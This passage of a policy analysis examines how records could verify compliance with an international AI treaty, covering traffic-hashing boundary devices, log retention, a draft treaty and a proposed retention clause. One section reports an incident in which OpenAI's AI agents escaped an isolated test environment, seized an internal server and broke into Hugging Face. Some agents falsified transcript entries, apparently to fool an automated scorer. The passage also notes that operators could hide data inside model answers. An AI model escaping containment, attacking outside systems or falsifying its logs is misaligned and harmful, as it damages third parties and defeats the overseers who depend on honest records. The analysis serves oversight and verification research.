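These figures cover only bare drives at today's prices. A working archive also needs electricity, a second copy and replacements for worn-out drives, so the real cost could be several times higher. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one year's drives would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre. Ten years' worth would cost less than 10%, or about 3% without the formatting. That expense is noticeable but doesn't justify rejecting a ten-year retention period.

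The verifier could save most of its own storage cost by hashing more packets together. One hash for every 100 packets would reduce its storage to two petabytes a year, or about €36,000. But each challenge would then cover more text, so the facility would have to repeat more work to test it. With a single hash for a whole month, the facility would have to repeat the month's work.

### What exists so far

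Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not yet built the device. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, and the site in their estimate would need about 8,000 times that. The components are more mature. Optical splitters are standard equipment, commercial network cards with programmable chips handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange monitors trading with dozens of network taps that record precise times. The researchers expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

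Nobody has tested whether the combination would withstand a skilled opponent. The design also leaves others to solve two hard problems, checking that the site has no other outside link and building the replay facility. Even with both solved, an operator might hide data inside a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a large model could leak out this way in under three days. They expect the risk to shrink as developers learn to make answers exactly repeatable, because the facility could then reject the smallest deviation.

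### What logs revealed about the Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can reconstruct from an AI company's logs, and how much can be missing. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

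OpenAI's August technical report gives a timeline, often to the minute. It starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to an internal server that supplied software packages. By late June, agents had taken control of the server. On 5 July, six days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage. If staff had wiped it instead, OpenAI might not have been able to trace the earlier steps.

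OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in at Hugging Face by comparing records with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. A verifier could likewise ask a withdrawing state's foreign customers and suppliers for their logs, which the state cannot delete.

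METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside review of the same incident. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

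The first records the researchers received were badly incomplete. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check them, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, and the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

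Other gaps remained:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In their tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- Resets of the agents' working environments had erased an estimated 3–4% of their activity.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently while looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. All the cases that the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
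- The agents might have deleted messages. They had administrator access to the server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board a day later.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing. METR lists the agents' errors among the main limitations of its review.

A verifier checking a state that had left an agreement would have the same problems and less help. OpenAI provided more transcripts after the researchers showed the first set was incomplete, but a state that had withdrawn could refuse. The researchers also arrived within three weeks of the attack and could question nine OpenAI staff, whereas in the 2036 example many of the people who ran the site in 2034 might have left.

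The researchers could test for completeness only because they had two separate records, the messages and the transcripts. Hashes from a boundary device would give a verifier its own second record, so the verifier could choose what to request and would notice if the operator held anything back. But the device would cover only traffic that crossed the boundary, so it would probably have captured the agents' connections to the internet but not the messages they exchanged inside OpenAI's network.

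### Customers' prompts and the duty to delete

The logs of a data centre that serves the public contain what its customers typed, including medical questions, legal problems and business secrets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and often lets people demand its erasure, though not if EU or national law requires the company to keep it. A state could therefore make long retention easier to defend by requiring it in a proportionate national law.

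That exception could disappear after a withdrawal. If an EU country left the agreement and repealed its retention law, a company there might have to delete logs that the remaining parties still wanted to see. A government that wanted to destroy the evidence could then say, perhaps correctly under the law, that it was protecting its citizens' privacy.

A rule that covered everything would be hard to justify as proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content of calls or messages, for between six months and two years. In 2025 an American judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chatbot conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds,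 and the duty to keep new conversations ended after less than five months. An AI agreement with a ten-year retention period would require much more than either measure.

One option is to delete the text after a few weeks and keep only the hashes, which protects customers best but rules out any later test. A verifier could still recover very short messages from the hashes by guessing the text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could uncover meaningful messages of up to about seven tokens within a month, and recommend at least ten tokens per packet. A rival with 1,000 such chips and ten years could reach eight or nine tokens, just below that minimum. Hashing 100 packets together removes the problem.

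Random sampling, which Baker and colleagues also list, would keep some of the text. If the verifier chose a few thousand hashes each year, soon after receiving them, the operator could delete the text behind the rest. The text of 3,200 records of 150 packets each comes to under 100 megabytes with formatting, and the questions would add little, so a sealed copy abroad would be easy to arrange. Such a sample can show whether the site as a whole reported its work honestly, but it is much less useful for following up a specific tip. If the engineer remembered a single suspicious night in 2034, the sample would contain about nine records from that date.

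With sealed storage, the operator would encrypt the full log and divide the key between itself and the verifier, so neither could read the text alone. This keeps every kind of check possible, but it costs the most and still conflicts with data protection law, because the personal data still exists. The operator could also destroy its part of the key after the state leaves the agreement.

Encrypting each customer's records under a separate key would let the operator honour an erasure request by destroying that key. But nobody could then check the erased records. At the 100,000-chip site, erasing the records of 0.8% of a year's work would leave as much computing unaccounted for as a forbidden run uses. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the operator to keep the time, length and model name of each erased record. The verifier could then estimate how much computing the record's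 work used without seeing what the customer wrote.

### If the operator deletes the data

Suppose the operator deletes the text from six weeks in mid-2034 as soon as its state leaves the agreement. The verifier can no longer test the work, but it still has the hashes and the time each one arrived. Unlike hashes that a developer submits, these prove that the data once existed, because the verifier's own processor computed them from passing traffic.

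The hashes do not show how much data is missing, because every hash has the same length however much data it covers. If each one covers 100 packets, the verifier can count the packets, but a packet may hold from a few bytes to about 1,500. For the verifier to measure the missing data, the agreement would have to let the device report sizes as well as hashes, which the published design does not include. Operators might object, since sizes reveal how much business a site is doing.

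The verifier could use the sizes to estimate how busy the chips were. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, the 100,000 chips could produce about 7.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six weeks. If the sizes accounted for only half that amount, about 50 million chip-hours would have no matching output, enough for seven runs at the cap. This would not prove a breach, because demand may have been low or the operator may have used a slower model. The verifier could compare the missing weeks with those before and after. Even if the sizes matched full-speed output, the operator might still have sent out filler, which only the deleted text could have exposed.

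Random challenges can measure deletions scattered through the log. If the operator fails to produce 64 of 3,200 requested records, about 2% of the log is probably missing, give or take half a percentage point. At this site, 2% of a year's chip time is 17.5 million chip-hours, enough for two and a half forbidden runs.

Missing records can also have innocent causes, such as failed drives, a bankrupt operator or customers' erasure requests. The pattern of the gaps may help to distinguish these from deliberate deletion. Erasure requests should affect many customers and dates, so a gap limited to the weeks the engineer named would be much more suspicious. An operator that knew this could spread out its deletions to make them look like customers' requests, unless it had to report each request to the verifier when it arrived.

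## A draft AI agreement, and a retention clause written for it

The most detailed public draft of an AI agreement would require members to report their chips and larger training runs, but a member that left would not have to keep any of the records behind those reports. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft on If Anyone Builds It, whose chip rules came up earlier, is a close variant.

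No government has adopted either text, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Even the US–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

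### What the draft limits and what it records

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the earlier examples. It limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computing to train as the draft would allow.

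An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would take the main decisions, and a technical body would do the daily work. Several articles create records:

| Article | Record | Who would hold it when a state leaves |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Code and data for each run above 10²² FLOP | The developer (inspectors may not take data off the site) |
| IV | Saved states of the model | The developer, and the technical body if it asked for them |
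| V | Register of chips in clusters larger than 16 H100s, updated at least every 90 days | The technical body and the US and Chinese governments |
| V | Notices of chip transfers and certificates of destruction | The same three |
| VI | Tracking of new chips from the factory to the data centre | The same three |
| VII | Operators' declarations of what their chips did, camera footage, power readings | Those three, for whatever reaches the technical body |

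The two governments appear in the table because Article X requires the technical body to pass on everything it receives. If China left, the United States would therefore still have China's chip register, much as it kept Russia's missile data. But none of these articles sets a period for which anyone must keep records, during membership or afterwards. The code, the data and most of the saved states would stay in the departing country, which could delete them.

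In the web version, by contrast, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* requires an international agency to keep reports on declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. The agency must then give all members enough information to judge for themselves. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* lets the agency re-run declared work at its own facility, which would take some files out of the country while the state was still a member. The article does not specify whether the agency would keep them.

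### Why the withdrawal article looks forward

A member may leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the other members certify that it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must also move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the Executive Council controls, or disable them permanently. *Article XV* in If Anyone Builds It has almost the same wording, and neither version mentions records.

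This follows from the drafters' belief that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. They care most about what a departing state could build next, and a breach two years earlier may seem to them of only historical interest by comparison. They also expect that if one state left to race ahead, others might follow. Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country, member or not, on credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. The drafters hope that certification and the removal of chips will make such attacks unnecessary.

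Even so, nobody could honestly certify that the state was unable to deploy a dangerous system without knowing whether it had already trained one. If the state secretly trained a dangerous model before it gave notice, removing the chips would leave the model's files behind. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

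The state might also refuse to give up its chips, especially if it was leaving in order to use them. The drafters concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These measures would limit what a state could do after leaving but would not show what it did before.

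The draft's procedures would also not help a member investigate an old breach. Article XI lets one party raise a concern about another, but a state that has left is no longer a party. Even during the notice year, every member of the Executive Council must agree to an inspection of a suspected site. If the United States or China gave notice, it could veto inspections of its own data centres until it left.

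### Four months or twelve

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead of twelve. He reasons that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started to build a data centre, members would want to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He chose four months because one developer had completed a large site in about that time, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre was 12 months. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a survey he cites have shorter notice periods.

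Finke also argues that states are more likely to join an agreement, and less likely to break it, if they can leave. The shorter period leaves less time to collect evidence, and he does not discuss records. But records matter more in his scenario than in the MIRI draft, because his members cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A breach damages a state's reputation only if the others can find out about it.

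Regular deposits would make the length of the notice period matter less. If members deposited their records every 90 days, the verifier would be missing at most the last 90 days of records when a state gave notice. The notice and retention periods also need not end together. A state could be free to train what it liked after four months and still have to keep its old records for years, since storing files would not slow down its new data centre.

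### A retention clause

The clause below is this reference's illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it. It would follow Article XV in the MIRI draft and uses the same terms. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. *Records.* Each Party ensures that operators on its territory keep, unaltered, (a) the full training-run record of every run above 10²² FLOP, (b) the chip register, with all transfer notices and destruction certificates, and (c) the usage log of every declared cluster, with the data needed to re-run the logged work.
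2. *Period.* The duty begins when an operator creates the record and lasts ten years. Withdrawal does not end or shorten it.
3. *Deposits.* Every 90 days, each Party sends the technical body its chip register and the hashes of all other records created since the last deposit. For every 10,000 H100s' worth of chips, the technical body chooses 300 entries at random from the usage log, tests them, and places sealed copies with the custodian. When the agreement takes effect, each Party also deposits hashes of the models that its developers have already trained above 10²² FLOP.
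4. *Custodian.* A state that the Party and the Executive Council both accept stores the copies. The Party, the technical body and the custodian each hold one part of the key. Any two parts open a copy, and only inside an isolated test facility.
5. *Freeze.* From the day a Party gives notice until one year after its exit, operators on its territory delete nothing that concerns their AI chips or training runs. Within 30 days of the notice, the Party brings its deposits up to date and names the site and the official responsible for each set of records.
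6. *Access.* Until the ten years end, any remaining Party may ask to test records if it presents evidence of a breach before the exit. An independent panel decides on the request, and the withdrawing state has no vote.
7. *Missing records.* A state that cannot produce a record has 60 days to explain why. If the explanation is not credible, the panel finds a breach of this article. The panel may then presume that the chips did forbidden work in the hours concerned, unless the state shows otherwise. This presumption does not justify Protective Actions under Article XII.

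Most of these provisions are meant to prevent a failure seen in an earlier case. The retention period starts when a record is made, not when an inquiry opens, which avoids the weakness of the Rome Statute's Article 127. The list in the first paragraph is short because the American rule on brokers' messages covered so much that firms broke it constantly. The freeze covers more than the list, but only for a limited time. It would have stopped shredding like Andersen's, which took place before its subpoena arrived.

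The opening deposit of hashes fills a gap like the one in North Korea's safeguards agreement, which did not clearly protect records from the years before it took effect. The deposit also makes the draft's limit on further training of older models easier to enforce, because the verifier cannot tell how much training a developer has added unless it knows what the model looked like on the agreement's first day. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues.

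The sample of 300 entries comes from a calculation. At the speed the drafters assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.2 days on 10,000 chips. Those chips have 21.9 million chip-hours in a quarter, so a forbidden run hidden in the log would make up 1.3% of it. If each entry covers the same amount of chip time, the chance that the sample includes at least one false entry is

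1 − (1 − 0.0128)³⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Spreading the run over several quarters or sites would not help the developer, because the sample grows with the number of chips and the time covered. A run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit for older models, is ten times smaller, and the sample would include part of it only about a third of the time. In both cases, the tests must also be able to identify a false entry in the sample.

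A duty that lasts ten years after exit may deter some states from joining. On Finke's reasoning, any limit on a state's freedom to leave has this effect. But the clause is much less demanding than Article XV, which would take away the state's chips. The duty ends on a fixed date, and it gives a state that leaves for honest reasons a way to clear itself. The draft also gives states a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. The objection is most serious for governments with secret military computing. Article VII already allows lighter checks at such sites, but a similar exception to the clause would leave the verifier with weaker evidence about the sites that concern it most.

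### Who should hold the copies

The treaty could give the copies to any of several custodians:

| Custodian | What happens to the copies after an exit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The departing state | They survive only if it wants them to | It can withhold or destroy them, as in Iran |
| The US and Chinese governments | Each keeps its copy of the other's records | Rivals can read each other's secrets |
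| The technical body alone | They survive if its host country stays in the agreement | One break-in could expose every member |
| A neutral state, with a divided key | They survive, and no single holder can read them | Two key-holders could collude |

The best holder depends on the type of record. Rival governments can hold each other's chip registers, as the United States and Russia did with their missile lists. The hashes can go to every member, which would make it almost impossible for the verifier to alter its own list unnoticed. The neutral state needs to hold the copies of files. The key is divided by a standard cryptographic method called secret sharing, so one part alone reveals nothing. Since any two parts are enough, a departing state could not make the copies useless by destroying its own part.

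The MIRI draft caps training runs low enough that theft from an archive of saved models is a much weaker objection than it would be under a high cap. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The archived models would have been trained with at most a quarter as much compute. Developers may get more out of each FLOP over time, but the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

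Code, customers' data and military work would still be sensitive. The sample limits how much of this leaves the country, and the test facility reports only whether an entry passed. Negotiators could reduce the remaining risk by letting the custodian destroy each sealed copy after its ten years.

### If the records are intact

Suppose a state gives notice on 1 January 2035 and leaves a year later. In February 2036 the engineer from the earlier examples reports that her company broke the cap in mid-2034. The remaining members show the panel her evidence, and the state produces the records.

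The verifier checks them against the hashes deposited in 2034, re-runs a selection of the work and adds up the chip time. If it finds the run, it has proved the breach with the state's own files. If the records pass and the unexplained time at all the state's declared sites comes to less than 280,000 chip-hours, those sites had no room for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (The figure is for H100s, so the verifier would have to convert the time of faster chips.)

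The verifier can then conclude that the run the engineer described did not take place at the declared sites. The engineer may have been mistaken, or the run may have used undeclared chips, so the panel should make no finding about the rest of the country.

### If the state refuses access

In the second outcome, the state says it still has the files but will not hand them over. Nobody can force it to without measures out of proportion to a dispute about old logs. The members also have less trade leverage than it seems, because under the draft they would already be refusing to sell chips to any state that had left.

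Members could instead offer relief by approving chip sales to a former member that kept and produced its records. If the state had obeyed Article XV and given up its chips, the Executive Council would control them and could return them or pay for them in stages as the state met its record duties. This incentive would fade, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. A state that had kept its chips and could make more would have little reason to accept the offer.

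The technical body and the custodian can open the sealed copies from mid-2034 without the state's consent, using their two parts of the key, and test them again, perhaps with better methods than they had at the time. If an entry fails, the members have evidence of a false declaration. If all the entries pass, a hidden run at a declared site is unlikely, since the sample had a 98% chance of including part of it. The copies may therefore largely clear a state even if it refuses to cooperate.

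The refusal still breaches the access paragraph, but by itself it is weak evidence of a forbidden run. The panel's presumption covers missing records. It should extend to withheld records only after the state has turned down an offer to test them in the isolated facility, because that offer removes the most respectable reason for refusing, the fear of espionage.

### If records disappear during the notice period

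In March 2035, two months after its government gives notice, the company wipes its logs for May to July 2034. The state is still a member, so inspectors can ask for any file on their list of hashes. In April they find files missing that were there in February, so they know roughly when the loss happened. The state cannot invoke the uncertainty over Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, because the treaty bound it in full at the time. The verifier can conclude at once that the state broke the freeze.

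Whether the deletion also points to a forbidden run depends on how often honest operators lose such records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this as

odds of a breach after the loss = odds before × (chance of loss if guilty ÷ chance of loss if innocent).

In an invented example, the probability of a breach is 10% before anyone notices that the records are lost. Without a retention duty, a guilty company might lose its records 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time, so the loss raises the probability of a breach only to 12%. With a retention duty, a freeze and regular checks, a guilty company might lose them 60% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time, so the loss raises the probability to 57%. If the engineer's report had already raised the probability to 50%, the loss would raise it to 92% under the same rules.

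The retention duty therefore makes missing records more informative, because it removes the usual innocent explanation, routine deletion. Even 92% falls short of the *Corfu Channel* standard of no reasonable doubt, so the clause makes the loss a breach in its own right and spells out the presumption, which the state accepts when it joins. The presumption does not permit an attack, such as bombing a data centre, because the records may have been lost by accident.

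Innocent losses will still happen, and Article XV would make them more common. It requires the state to dismantle its clusters in the same year as the freeze, when staff are moving equipment and leaving their jobs. It would be sensible to copy the records before removing the chips. An operator can also protect itself by reporting each failed drive when it fails, since an explanation given in 2034 is more credible than one first offered in 2036.

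The size of the gap matters too, but negotiators could not simply excuse small gaps, because almost any gap could hide illegal training of an older model. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes less than three hours on 10,000 H100s. A workable rule might apply the presumption only to gaps of more than 280,000 chip-hours across all of a state's sites, or to smaller gaps that coincide with other evidence. The three missing months in this example would exceed that threshold at any site with more than about 130 chips.

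### If the records were false before notice

The last outcome is the hardest to detect because hashes cannot expose it. In mid-2034 the company logs its forbidden run as a weather simulation and deposits the log's hash on time, six months before its government gives notice. After the exit, the state hands over the false log without objecting.

The clause relies on the quarterly tests to catch this. In 2034 the technical body re-runs the sampled entries, and an entry for a weather simulation that never happened should fail unless the company can supply a real simulation that fits the log. If it fails, the company cannot blame a later clerk or accuse the verifier of forgery, because its own deposit shows that it submitted the false entry in 2034. Inspectors would also still have access to the site and its staff at that point.

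If the sample misses the false entries or the tests do not recognise them, the verifier will wrongly conclude that the log is sound, and could not tell this case from the first outcome. Any finding that clears a state should therefore give the probability that the tests would have caught a false log, and stay open to revision until the ten years end.

The engineer's report is then the best remaining chance. She can name the weeks and the machines, so the verifier can request every entry from those dates instead of a random sample. Article X of the draft requires members to offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families. The remaining members would still owe her that protection after her own government left.
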